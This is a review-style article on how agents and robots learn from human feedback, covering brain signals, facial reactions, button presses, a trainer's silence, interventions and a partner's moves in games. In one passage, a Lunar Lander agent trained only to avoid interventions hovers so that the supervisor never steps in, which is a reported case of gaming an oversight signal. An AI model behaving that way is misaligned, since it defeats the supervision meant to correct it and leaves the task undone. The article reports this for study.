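Santaniello and colleagues suggest that adjusting the Q-value target worked best because the target influences the policy most directly. This can't be the full explanation, because the reward is part of the target, so adding the same amount to either one has the same effect. The adjustments probably differed in size, because the formula scales each one to typical values of the number it changes, and the reward for one step is usually much smaller than the total of all future rewards.

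The recordings helped most when the arm received them at the start of training. They helped somewhat when introduced after it had reached a 20 percent success rate, but not when introduced later. Recordings of people watching also led to faster learning than recordings of people playing, probably because about half the watched steps were good, while the players were not experts.

To check that the brain signal caused the improvement, the researchers randomly reversed some of the decoder's answers. As they reversed more, the gains from changing the Q-value target shrank and the results moved closer to those of the comparison arm. This is good evidence that the decoder's answers mattered.

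However, some of the gain may have come from enlarging the targets, regardless of the decoder's output. The researchers made the two-level decoder no better than chance by reversing its answers half the time. For the recordings of people watching, the arm then did about as well as with the three-level decoder, which had still beaten the comparison arm in most conditions.

The decoders had also trained on data from all the available participants, so the experiment does not show that a newcomer's brain activity would help. Training an agent on the original performance labels would have been a useful comparison. It would have shown how much the decoder's mistakes impaired learning, and whether the brain signal added anything to labels the researchers already had. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match the participants' own judgements, and list live learning and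 a physical robot as next steps.

### Live learning in simulated traffic

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent live from fNIRS in Flappy Bird, Lunar Lander or this robot task, but researchers have done so in simulated driving. In *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had ten people watch a car that might have to brake for another vehicle or a pedestrian. At first, each person pressed a key whenever the situation felt risky, and the researchers used these key presses as labels to train a separate decoder for each person. Unlike the labels from ten policies, these labels recorded what the watcher felt.

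The decoders distinguished risky moments from safe ones with an average accuracy of 77 percent, weighting both kinds equally. During live training, when a decoder detected risk, control switched to a standard formula for keeping a safe distance, and the agent learned to imitate its actions. The agent learned faster than one without this help and drove more safely early on.

The formula supplied the correct action, though, and the passenger's brain activity only determined when to use it. A sensor measuring the distance to the car in front might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this. Each agent also had only 30 training episodes with a person in each scenario, because people can't wear the device indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the delay makes sudden dangers difficult to detect.

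Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment with 20 participants in *Brain-in-the-Loop Learning for Intelligent Vehicle Decision-Making*. They combined the live brain signal with a calculated measure of driving risk and gave the result to the agent as an input. In continuously dangerous traffic, this agent stayed cautious and avoided potential collisions better than agents trained without a person. The blood-flow signal's delay of several seconds should matter less there, because the danger lasts longer than the delay.

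## A player's reactions to a computer partner in Space Invaders

The spectators in Robotaxi only watched the bus, but someone who plays alongside an agent also reacts to their own successes and mistakes. Candon, the Yale researcher, told AIhub about a woman who suddenly looked confused and upset while playing Space Invaders with a computer partner. An alien had just hit her spaceship, and she had lost a life for the first time. A decoder could have mistaken her reaction for a complaint about the partner.

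The clip comes from an online experiment in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the faces and head movements of busy players still show what they think of their partner.

### Early and late help

In this version of the game, rows of enemies move down the screen while two spaceships shoot at them from below. The participant starts on the left and the partner on the right, but both can move anywhere. Each player earns points for enemies destroyed on their own side, no matter who shot them.

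The partner followed one of two simple scripts. The early helper crossed to the participant's side twice while enemies remained on its own side. The late helper crossed only after clearing its own side. Every participant played one game with each helper, and the researchers varied the order.

The researchers did not tell participants to cooperate or compete, and did not ask them to react expressively. But like the observers in Robotaxi, participants knew that a camera was recording them and had agreed to let the researchers publish the images.

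The researchers kept 194 of the 360 people recruited. They excluded those who withdrew, had a poor internet connection or had too little usable webcam footage. An agent relying on a home webcam would face some of the same problems.

At the end, 116 people preferred the late helper, 50 preferred the early one and 28 had no preference. *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) reports that how helpful players found the partner depended more on feelings, such as how annoying it was, than on how many points it scored for them. Rewarding the partner for those points would therefore have missed much of what players cared about.

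### Predicting the preferred partner

Candon and colleagues trained models to predict which of the three answers each person had given: early, late or no preference. They compared different combinations of four inputs:

- Survey answers, which people gave after each game, covered matters such as how much they liked the partner's behaviour and how annoying or competent they found it.
- Nonverbal signals came from OpenFace, the program used in Robotaxi. The researchers reduced each game to 59 numbers describing the activity of facial muscles and how much the head and eyes moved.
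- Demographics included age, gender, personality and how often the person played video games.
- Game events included final scores, lives left and how many enemies each player had destroyed on the other's side.

The researchers trained each model on 193 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every person. Each model therefore had to predict the preference of someone it hadn't been trained on, which the blood-flow decoders had failed to do.

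The researchers averaged the F1 scores for the three answers. Accuracy would be misleading, because a model that always answered "late" would be right 60 percent of the time. Such a model's average F1 score is only 0.25, and guessing at random in proportion to the true answers scored 0.33.

| Type of model | Survey only | Survey and nonverbal signals | Best score with added context | Context added |
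|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Game events |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 | Demographics and game events |
| Small neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | Demographics and game events |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 | Demographics |

All four models clearly beat guessing. Adding nonverbal signals improved three of them by 0.03 to 0.06 but made the fourth, a nearest-neighbours model, worse. The researchers suspect that this model was sensitive to unusual reactions, or that the signals added too many features for so few participants.

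A gain of 0.06 is small in a sample of this size. Only 28 people had no preference, but their group counts for a third of the score. If a model predicts "no preference" 28 times, each additional correct prediction raises the score by about 0.012, so five more correct predictions could account for the whole gain.

The comparison may also favour the nonverbal signals. The researchers tried several ways of preparing each input and reported the best score for each combination of inputs. They describe four ways of preparing the survey answers and 20 of preparing the nonverbal signals, giving up to 80 pairings. The best of 80 attempts will usually look better than the best of four, even if the extra data are useless. However, they tuned the models' settings using survey answers alone, which should have favoured the survey.

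It is less clear how much the improvement would help an agent. The survey asked people how much they liked each partner, which is very close to what the models had to predict. An agent that can give a player a questionnaire could ask which behaviour the player prefers. Reactions would be most useful when there is no survey, but the paper reports no model that used nonverbal signals alone.

In a random forest that used all four inputs, the three most important variables were survey answers, followed by two combinations of facial measurements. These combinations drew mainly on blinking in the game with the late helper, and on raised eyebrows and mouth movements in the game with the early helper. Blinking could reflect concentration as much as an opinion of the partner.

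### A frown without its cause

The best-scoring version of every type of model used some context, and Candon and colleagues conclude that context is important for interpreting nonverbal behaviour. This is plausible, since a person who sees the woman's spaceship disappear will interpret her frown correctly. But the models could not link her frown to that event, because they received only totals for a whole game. The totals might show that she finished with three lives, but not that she frowned just after losing the fourth.

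Some versions separated the partner's visits to the participant's side from the rest of the game, with a margin of about seven seconds before and after each visit. This would help if people reacted mainly to the visits. But if the woman had lost a life during a visit, her frown would have counted as a reaction to the partner.

Game events may also have improved the predictions without helping to interpret faces. For example, a player might dislike a partner that destroys too many of her enemies, whatever her expression. Separating these explanations would require a model that uses survey answers and game events but no nonverbal signals, and the researchers do not report one.

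The experiment also did not train an agent. The partner followed its script regardless of the player's expression, and each prediction was about which of two complete games the player preferred. To learn a better policy, the partner would need feedback during the game on whether the player welcomed a particular visit. The final preference cannot provide this, because a player who preferred the late helper may still have been glad of one early visit.

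### Reactions that fade

A decoder for single visits needs judgements that people make during the game. *REACT* includes such judgements in about 864 minutes of recordings of 72 people playing Space Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot that sat beside them. Players pressed one key to approve of the robot's play and another to disapprove, so researchers can compare their faces with their explicit feedback. A second set of recordings shows 40 people with a robot photographer that told jokes, asked them to smile and changed its pose. These people also rated the robot's actions.

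The researchers used the recordings to test whether people become less expressive over time. They added up the activity of the facial muscles that OpenFace measures. The total shows how much a face is moving but not whether the person is pleased.

Each person played six games with the Nao robot. It stayed on its own side in games one and two, visited the player's side three times per game in games three and four, and visited once at the end of games five and six. Players' faces were significantly more active during all the visits in games three and four than during those in games five and six. They were also more active during the first visit of game three than during the third visit of game four.

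Fading interest is one explanation, but the visits differed in other ways. Everyone experienced the robot's strategies in the same order, and in the last two games Nao came over only after clearing its own side. Nao also announced its first visit aloud in games three and four, but not its later ones, so people may have reacted to its voice. Comparing the first visits of these two games would be fairer, but *REACT* describes no significant difference between them.

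In the separate photography sessions, expressiveness declined slightly over 24 robot actions, although the correlation was weak. It tended to rise within each series of four actions before a photograph. This suggests that an agent can't correct for fading with a single steady adjustment.

A robot that expects equally strong reactions throughout a session may mistake a muted frown late in the session for indifference. It could instead compare each expression with the person's recent behaviour, but it would still have to tell whether a weaker reaction meant that the person had become used to the robot, lost interest or started to like what it was doing.

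### Reminding a busy player

The recordings with Nao come from an experiment on explicit feedback, which Candon describes in her dissertation. The researchers told players that the robot knew how to play but not how to be a good teammate, and that their feedback would improve its future behaviour. The robot did not learn during the session.

After excluding one person, the researchers analysed feedback from 71 players, who pressed the feedback keys about eight times a minute on average. The median was about four. Candon told AIhub that people gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. This differs from Tetris, where trainers stopped because they thought the agent would not improve.

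More than 80 percent of the key presses were positive. When players were asked why they had pressed the keys, 30 percent gave "randomly" as one of their reasons. So even deliberate feedback can be a poor guide to what someone thinks.

In games three and four, Nao reminded players to give feedback. Some players heard the reminder before the robot first crossed to their side, and others heard it after the robot had returned. Nao said feedback would help either "me" become a better player or "us" become a better team.

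In the ten seconds after an early reminder, players pressed the keys at a rate of 22 times a minute, compared with 12 after a late one, a difference of fewer than two presses per reminder. They also responded sooner, after 3.2 seconds instead of 6.4. Early reminders probably worked better because the robot then did something new for players to judge.

The wording made no significant difference to how much feedback players gave. But players who heard "we" felt that their feedback was more helpful, and they found the robot more likeable and less annoying.

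The timing result calls for some caution because the two groups already differed in games one and two, before any reminder. The researchers then looked for characteristics that could explain the difference, such as how often people had pressed the keys in the tutorial, and adjusted for them. The increase was also brief. Over whole games, early reminders did not produce significantly more feedback, and players responded less to the reminder in game four than in game three.

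Candon points out that the experiment measured the amount of feedback people gave but not its quality. Someone who wants to get back to the game might respond to a reminder by pressing a button carelessly. Candon has also proposed using facial reactions to decide when to ask for feedback. A robot that detects a possible frown could ask whether its last action was wrong, much like the robot arm that paused to ask whether everything was going to plan.

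### Combining buttons with actions

Candon told AIhub that she originally wanted robots to learn only from implicit feedback, but found this so hard that she began combining it with explicit feedback. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) gives the example of someone who likes to put pepperoni on a pizza before cheese. If a robot hands her the cheese first, she may not think the mistake is worth pressing a "bad job" button, but she might still roll her eyes and put an ingredient aside.

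The pizza-making model from 2026 uses the second kind of reaction, the person's own actions, and leaves out the eye-rolling. Experiments with language games also treat a partner's behaviour as a training signal. In the pizza task, the robot already knows which ingredients belong on the pizza. It has to learn the person's preferences about how to make it, such as the order of the ingredients and how many can be on the table at once. The model gives each action a the reward

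R(s, a) = G(s, a) + λ w · φ(s, a),

where G rewards progress towards the finished pizza and φ describes the action in terms of possible preferences. The weights w say how much the person cares about each preference, and λ sets the importance of preferences relative to progress. The robot's actions and the person's have different features but share the same w, so the robot can learn from watching her.

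In the model, the person usually takes high-reward actions but sometimes does not. The model uses the same kind of rule as Xu and colleagues' method for learning an extra reward, with R in place of the Q-values. A number β sets how consistently she chooses the best action. The model applies the same rule to her button presses, which judge the robot's actions. Approval counts as evidence that the robot's action was better than the alternatives, and disapproval as evidence that it was worse. The robot then looks for the weights that best explain all the actions and presses so far.

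The value of β strongly affects how much a robot infers from a person's mistake. Suppose a person can add either sauce or cheese first, and her preferred choice has a reward 0.5 higher than the other. She prefers to add cheese first but absent-mindedly adds the sauce. If the robot assumes a β of 1, it treats this as weak evidence that she prefers sauce first, favouring that explanation by about 1.6 to 1. If it assumes a β of 10, it favours that explanation by about 148 to 1.

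Candon and colleagues first tested the model in 100 simulated collaborations, each producing ten pizzas, and measured the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. They then tested it with 21 people, who each made three pizzas with a real robot arm. For these people, the researchers also calculated how often a robot acting on the estimated weights would fail to choose the best action.

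| Feedback used | Error in simulation | Error with real people | Wrong robot actions with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| Person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

The simulation results strongly favour combining the two, but the test was easy because the simulated person pressed a button at every step, never pressed the wrong one and chose actions by the same formula the robot used to interpret them. The robot's estimates were significantly worse when it assumed the wrong β for her actions.

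With real people, the differences between the three methods were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Combining the signals gave the smallest error in the weights, but using actions alone led to slightly fewer wrong robot actions. A user would be more likely to notice wrong actions than errors in the weights, so the results are better evidence for learning from people's actions than for using buttons as well.

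The preferences in this test were also partly artificial. Participants chose one from a set, and the researchers checked that they understood it before the test began. The researchers could then compare the estimates with a known preference, but people may follow a rule they have just discussed more consistently than their everyday habits. The learning took place afterwards on the recorded data, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have preferred working with the adapted robot.

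Learning from a person's actions also works only if those actions show how she wants the robot to behave. That is a reasonable assumption when making pizza, because someone who adds cheese first probably wants the robot to fetch it first. It would work less well in Space Invaders, where the way a player shoots at her own enemies reveals little about whether she wants help with them.

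## What a trainer's silence says in a virtual dog-training game

The people who played Space Invaders beside the Nao robot typically pressed the feedback keys about four times a minute, so most of the robot's moves got no response. TAMER learns nothing from a move that gets no response. But an agent that knows the trainer's habits can learn from a missing response. In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues tested this idea in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, using a game in which people train a cartoon dog.

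### Chasing rats out of a cornfield

The dog stands in the middle of a field. Every two seconds a rat approaches from one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog runs up, down, left or right. The trainer can reward it, punish it or do nothing. The program controlling the dog has no information about how the 12 points relate to the four directions, so it has to learn the right move for each point separately. The dog's moves have no effect on where the next rat appears, which makes the game much simpler than Mario. The trainer ends the session when she thinks the dog has learned the task or can't get any better.

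In a longer paper on the same research, Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions by how often people responded to right and wrong moves. They recruited volunteers from a university and dog-training groups, and later ran the game with paid online workers.

| Trainer's habit | After right moves | After wrong moves | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually responds | Usually responds | 41% | 86% |
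| Mostly rewards | Usually responds | Usually silent | 55% | 11% |
| Mostly punishes | Usually silent | Usually responds | 3% | 1% |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 1% | 2% |

Many dog trainers avoid punishment, which probably explains much of the difference between the two groups. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on rewards. The paid workers also earned a bonus if the agent got 90 percent of its moves right, which gave them a reason to respond to every move. Some of them trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, but this made no significant difference to their habits.

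### What a missing response implies

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. The first, μ⁺, is the chance that she stays silent after a move she thinks is right, and μ⁻ is the same chance for a move she thinks is wrong. The error rate ε is the chance that she misjudges the move. The probabilities of silence are then

P(silence | right move) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong move) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

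Suppose for now that the trainer never misjudges a move. She mostly punishes, staying silent after 80 percent of right moves and 10 percent of wrong ones. The dog makes a move that has an even chance of being right, and she does nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the move was right is now

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.89.

A trainer who mostly rewards might have the two percentages reversed, staying silent after 10 percent of correct moves and 80 percent of wrong ones. Silence then lowers the chance that the move was correct to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11 percent. If a balanced trainer is silent after 10 percent of both correct and wrong moves, the chance stays at 50 percent.

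A trainer's mistakes make her silence weaker evidence. If the trainer who mostly punishes misjudges 5 percent of moves, her silence raises the chance that a move was correct from 50 percent to 85 percent, compared with 89 percent if she made no mistakes. From people's responses, Loftin and colleagues estimated average error rates of 8.5 percent for the volunteers and 3.4 percent in the first study with paid workers. Some volunteers said they had pressed the wrong button or responded too late.

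Methods that turn feedback into numbers don't handle silence well. If a reward is +1 and a punishment is −1, silence is presumably 0. *Learning Something from Nothing*, a paper on how people train virtual agents, points out that an agent has no basis for choosing between accepting 0, which is better than −1, and trying another action that might earn +1.

### Learning the task and the trainer's habits

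Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. The simpler is SABL, short for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. For each of the 12 points, SABL keeps a probability that each of the four directions is right. After every turn, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the trainer's response or silence. The dog always takes the most probable direction.

SABL needs values for μ⁺ and μ⁻ before training starts. If a designer sets them equal, the algorithm ignores silence. If she makes the wrong one larger, the algorithm treats silence as evidence that an action was wrong when it suggests the action was right, or vice versa.

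I-SABL, or inferring SABL, estimates the trainer's habits during training from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which move is right. Suppose it starts by treating three kinds of trainer as equally likely. A balanced trainer is silent after 10 percent of moves, whether right or wrong. One who mostly rewards is silent after 10 percent of right moves and 90 percent of wrong ones, and one who mostly punishes is silent after 90 percent of right moves and 10 percent of wrong ones. If the dog makes a move already established as wrong and the trainer stays silent, the probability that she mostly rewards rises from 33 percent to 82 percent. If she is then silent after a move in a new situation, the probability that this move was right falls from 50 percent to about 19 percent.

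This example ignores errors and considers only three kinds of trainer. In the dog game, I-SABL considers every combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1. It starts with a guess at the right moves, works out which habits would best explain the trainer's responses, and uses those habits to improve the guess. It repeats this until the guess stops changing. At each step, it chooses the move with the highest score for each situation:

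score = α(n₊ − n₋) + βn₀

Here n₊, n₋ and n₀ count how often the trainer rewarded, punished or ignored that move in that situation. The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive if her silences tend to follow right moves, negative if they tend to follow wrong ones, and close to zero if she is about equally likely to stay silent after either. If a trainer has an error rate of 5 percent and is silent after 10 percent of right moves and 90 percent of wrong ones, one silence counts against a move about 60 percent as much as one punishment.

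Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers on a 15-by-15 grid to test how much the assumed habits matter. The agent had to work out which task the trainer had in mind from 192 possibilities, each with a goal and sometimes obstacles to avoid. The table shows the average number of steps this took.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balance | SABL with the correct habit | SABL with the opposite habit |
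|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | 51 | Usually failed |

Ignoring the trainer's silence more than doubled the time needed to learn, and misreading it usually prevented learning. Having to infer the trainer's habits hurt I-SABL's performance only a little with the trainer who mostly rewarded, and somewhat more with the one who mostly punished. The punishing trainer gave I-SABL only about 15 explicit responses on average, because there was less and less to punish as the agent improved. But these trainers followed the same formula that the algorithms assume, so the test was bound to favour the algorithms.

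### Two studies with volunteers

In the first study with real trainers, 126 people took part and 71 completed at least one session. Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two methods that count a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, then choose the move with the highest average. One ignores silence, while the other counts it as 0. The dog learned all 12 correct moves in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, but in only 17 and 19 percent with the numerical methods.

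SABL assumed a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence, so this result is not evidence for learning from silence. The advantage must have come from other differences. For example, SABL used only the trainer's last response to a move, which let her correct a mistake immediately, while the numerical methods added up all her feedback for that move.

The second study did test silence by comparing I-SABL with the balanced version of SABL. Of 43 people, 26 completed at least one session. The dog learned every move in 50 percent of sessions with I-SABL and 23 percent with SABL. I-SABL was no faster than SABL at getting half or three quarters of the moves right. This makes sense, because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence.

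These trainers suited I-SABL unusually well. All but four had experience training dogs, and most relied on rewards, so their silences were frequent and informative. The paid workers usually responded to both right and wrong moves, so I-SABL could have learned much less from their silences. Loftin and colleagues also counted only sessions that trainers deliberately ended, so the results leave out people who gave up.

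Both algorithms assume that a trainer's habits stay the same throughout a session. In the first study, people changed habits between the first and second halves of about 15 percent of sessions, most often from mostly rewarding to balanced. One participant described rewarding every right move at first and then only some, while ignoring wrong moves throughout. Late in that session, silence was much weaker evidence of a mistake than at the start.

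### Praise that depends on past behaviour

Several of the same researchers then challenged the more basic assumption that a trainer's response depends only on whether a move is right. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which online workers taught a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each worker was told that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route.

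The dog made three trips, and the worker rated every step on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (strong praise). On the first two trips the dog behaved as described. On the third, every dog took the roundabout route. Workers rated the first step of that route +9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Workers who saw the step as an improvement therefore praised it mildly, while the others criticized it.

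MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the return the agent expects in state s if it follows its current policy. Suppose the best action has a Q-value of 1 and the only alternative has a Q-value of 0. If the agent chooses the best action 20 percent of the time, V is 0.2 and the advantage of that action is 0.8. Once the agent chooses it 90 percent of the time, its advantage is only 0.1, and it reaches 0 when the agent always chooses it. A trainer who gives feedback in this way praises a new skill warmly and then gradually stops. This could be one reason why trainers press their buttons less over time, along with fatigue and the belief that the agent won't improve.

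The experiment fits this account only roughly. If a dog was already alright, another alright step should have an advantage of about zero, but this dog got the lowest average rating. That rating should have gone to the good dog, which had become worse. The difference between the two groups was not significant, so the experiment shows that past behaviour affects feedback, but not that people follow this formula.

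An algorithm that treats silence as criticism can go wrong when a trainer gives less praise over time. Suppose SABL assumes the trainer described above, who is silent after 10 percent of right moves and 90 percent of wrong ones. If she rewards a move ten times and then stops because the dog has mastered it, 17 silences are enough to outweigh the ten rewards, and the dog would then prefer a move it had never tried.

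MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers whose praise fades. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly:

Δθ = αf ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The numbers θ determine the policy π, α sets the size of the adjustment, and f is the trainer's feedback. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that would make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ that way, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent trying unlikely actions less often. When the trainer is silent, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change, so she can stop praising a skill without erasing it.

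An agent using TAMER can unlearn a skill when praise for it weakens. In one demonstration, a trainer gave a wheeled robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball. She later rewarded it once for the same behaviour, and the robot moved forward. TAMER had predicted a larger reward, so it treated the smaller one as a correction. COACH would have made the robot more likely to stay still.

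One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned three of them but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. The only trainer had helped design COACH and was likely to give the kind of feedback it needs, so the test shows that COACH can work but isn't a fair comparison with TAMER. COACH learns nothing when a trainer who mostly rewards silently ignores a wrong move, whereas I-SABL was built to learn from that silence.

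### When the trainer can take over

In more recent work on robots, silence means not intervening. A person holding a controller watches the robot and takes over when she thinks it is going wrong. Bıyık explains in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that the robot can treat this silence as approval, much like silence from a trainer who only punishes, provided that the person is present and able to step in.

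How much approval her silence implies depends on how easy it is to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include this in a model of when people take over. In simplified form, the probability is

P(intervene) = Φ(Q_person − Q_robot − c),

where Q_person is the value of what the person would do, Q_robot is the value of what she expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of intervening. The function Φ turns the result into a probability: 0 becomes 50 percent, 1 becomes 84 percent and −1 becomes 16 percent.

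Suppose the robot's next action has a 50 percent chance of being as good as the person's and a 50 percent chance of being worse by 2. If c is 1, she lets a bad action pass 16 percent of the time and a good one 84 percent of the time, so her silence raises the chance that the action was good from 50 to 84 percent. If c is 3, she lets most bad actions pass, so her silence raises that chance to only about 54 percent.

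Korkmaz and Bıyık used the model to train a robot arm to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The arm could not do this at first. After four rounds of three attempts each, with a person intervening when necessary, it succeeded 80 percent of the time. Methods without such a model made little progress. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

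The model considers each moment separately, but people often wait to see whether a robot will recover. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's individual actions were about as good when people intervened as when they did not, but its recent progress had usually stalled or reversed before an intervention. Silence after one clumsy action is therefore weak evidence that the action was right, and a longer silence may mean only that the robot is still making progress.

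Teegavarapu and colleagues' own learning method gives the robot a temporary bonus for actions the person took while in control, which encourages it to explore similar ones. It doesn't count silence as approval. They also built a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. Tests with this supervisor ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with four real people. Rankings from simulated supervisors that reacted to single bad actions or intervened at random agreed less well with the human tests.

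People can also intervene too late. If a driver takes over just before a car hits a tree, she was silent while the car drifted off the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) asked people supervising a simulated car to label each intervention on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. Their method uses the labels to learn which stretches of driving were worse than others, without assuming that every moment before an intervention was equally bad.

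On a simulated highway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34 percent of tests. A policy that only copied people's corrections did so in 85 percent, and one that counted most of the driving without interventions as good did so in every test. But at a roundabout, counting silence as approval led to slightly fewer failures than copying alone. The labels require people to judge their own delays, which offsets some of the effort saved by learning from silence.

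Even a prompt and attentive supervisor may not convey everything the agent needs to learn. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives an example from Lunar Lander in which the supervisor steps in only when the spacecraft descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor had no reason to step in and the spacecraft never landed.

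Pronovost and colleagues address this by starting with a policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task. The agent receives a penalty for each intervention and another for departing from this policy, so it changes mainly the behaviour that people object to. In their example, the spacecraft then landed successfully. The method still depends on a useful starting policy, because an agent that begins by hovering would cause no interventions and so incur no penalty for continuing to hover.

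## Learning from a partner's next move in instruction and reference games

In a cooperative game, a partner's ordinary moves can provide information similar to a deliberate correction, such as taking the controls from a robot, because she needs the other player to do well. If a program tells her to fetch the red card and she brings back the blue one, the instruction was probably unclear, even if she never complains.

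Researchers at Cornell University have trained programs to learn from a partner's next move in two games. In CerealBar, a program learned to write instructions by observing where people went. In a picture game, a language model learned to follow descriptions by rereading what people typed after its moves.

### Where the follower went

CerealBar is set in a three-dimensional world of houses, trees and ponds, with cards lying on the ground. Two players collect sets of three cards that all differ in colour, shape and number of symbols, and score a point for each set. The leader sees the whole map but the follower sees only what is in front of her, so the leader has to tell her in writing where to go.

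In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) put a program in the leader's role and people in the follower's. A fixed planner chose the next set of cards and the shortest path for each player. A language model, first trained on 360 games between people, then turned the follower's planned path into an instruction. The follower never saw that path, and the instruction had worked if she visited the planned cards.

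An instruction may still be useful if the follower doesn't take the planned path. Suppose the plan leads to a blue square, but the model writes "get the yellow star" and the follower does exactly that. The instruction describes her path well, even though it describes the plan badly. The researchers could therefore keep it as a positive example, paired with her path instead of the planned one, though this would be a mistake if she had just got lost.

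To tell these cases apart, the main version of the system asked the follower two yes-or-no questions after each instruction: whether she had followed all of it and found everything correct, and whether the instruction was well written.

| Follower's answers | Did her path match the plan? | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "no" | Yes or no | Instruction with the planned path, labelled −1 |
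| Both "yes" | No | Instruction with her own path, labelled +1 |
| Both "yes" | Yes | Instruction with each path, labelled +1 |

Training makes the model more likely to write instructions labelled +1 and less likely to write those labelled −1. The negative examples need a brake. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a few bad instructions could dominate the training. Kojima and colleagues multiply the effect of each negative example by

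P(now) / P(then),

where P(then) is the probability the model gave the instruction when it wrote it and P(now) is the current one. If the probability has fallen from 0.02 to 0.002, the example counts a tenth as much as it did at first. Without this correction, training on negative examples made the system largely unusable.

The researchers alternated between collecting about 100 games and retraining the model on all the data so far. Over 14 rounds, they collected 1,445 games with 27,031 instructions for $2,895. The share of instructions that led followers to do what the planner intended rose from 44.7 to 79.3 percent, and the average score rose from 4.5 to 10.4. Instructions to collect three cards remained difficult, but their success rate rose from 1.6 to 32.9 percent.

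To check whether followers had become better at the game, the researchers brought back the first model in the last round without telling them. It succeeded 45.1 percent of the time, almost the same as at the start, so the improvement came from changes in the model.

The two questions are explicit feedback, so this result does not come from behaviour alone. In a separate seven-round experiment, the researchers tested a version that ignored the answers and labelled each instruction only by whether the follower had completed the planned task. Its success rate improved about as much as the full system's, but followers reported less often that everything was correct. Having to answer the questions may also have made them play more carefully.

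Judging instructions by their results can also miss vague ones, because a follower who finds the right card by wandering around produces the same label as one who had clear directions. The model's instructions became shorter over time, its vocabulary shrank, and it sometimes left out landmarks that followers needed. In samples of 100 faulty instructions, the number that left out necessary details rose from 8 in the first round to 26 in the last. But most other faults declined and faulty instructions became much rarer, so the rate among all instructions rose only from about 5.5 to 7 per 100.

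### A button in the same game

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, reversed the roles. A person wrote instructions for a program and pressed buttons to approve or disapprove of its actions as it followed them. To allow for reaction time, Suhr and Artzi matched each press with what the program had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier.

About 63 percent of the program's actions received feedback this way. When an action had none, the researchers usually gave it the label of the next action that did, if there was one within eight steps. This raised the share of labeled actions to 82 percent, with about 7 percent of the labels wrong. People pressed buttons much more often here than when playing Space Invaders beside the Nao robot, probably because they didn't have to defend a spaceship at the same time.

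After 11 rounds and 3,368 games, the program carried out 82.1 percent of instructions correctly, up from 66.7 percent. When the researchers brought back the first version, it scored 70.4 percent with the now more experienced leaders. They estimate that people's adaptation explains roughly a fifth of the improvement.

These figures can't show whether agents learn better from button presses or from a partner's behaviour, because writing an instruction and following one are different tasks. A button press can mark a single wrong turn, whereas a follower's path shows how well a whole sentence worked but not which word misled her. But the follower gives this feedback just by playing, while the leader has to keep judging the program as it moves.

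### Rereading a picture game

A partner's words can also show whether a move was right. The language model in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* learned from people's replies in a game called MultiRef. Both players see the same ten tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric shapes, but in different orders. The person knows which three to five are targets and describes them in writing. The model selects or deselects tangrams in response. They win if the model selects all the targets and nothing else before each player has had ten turns.

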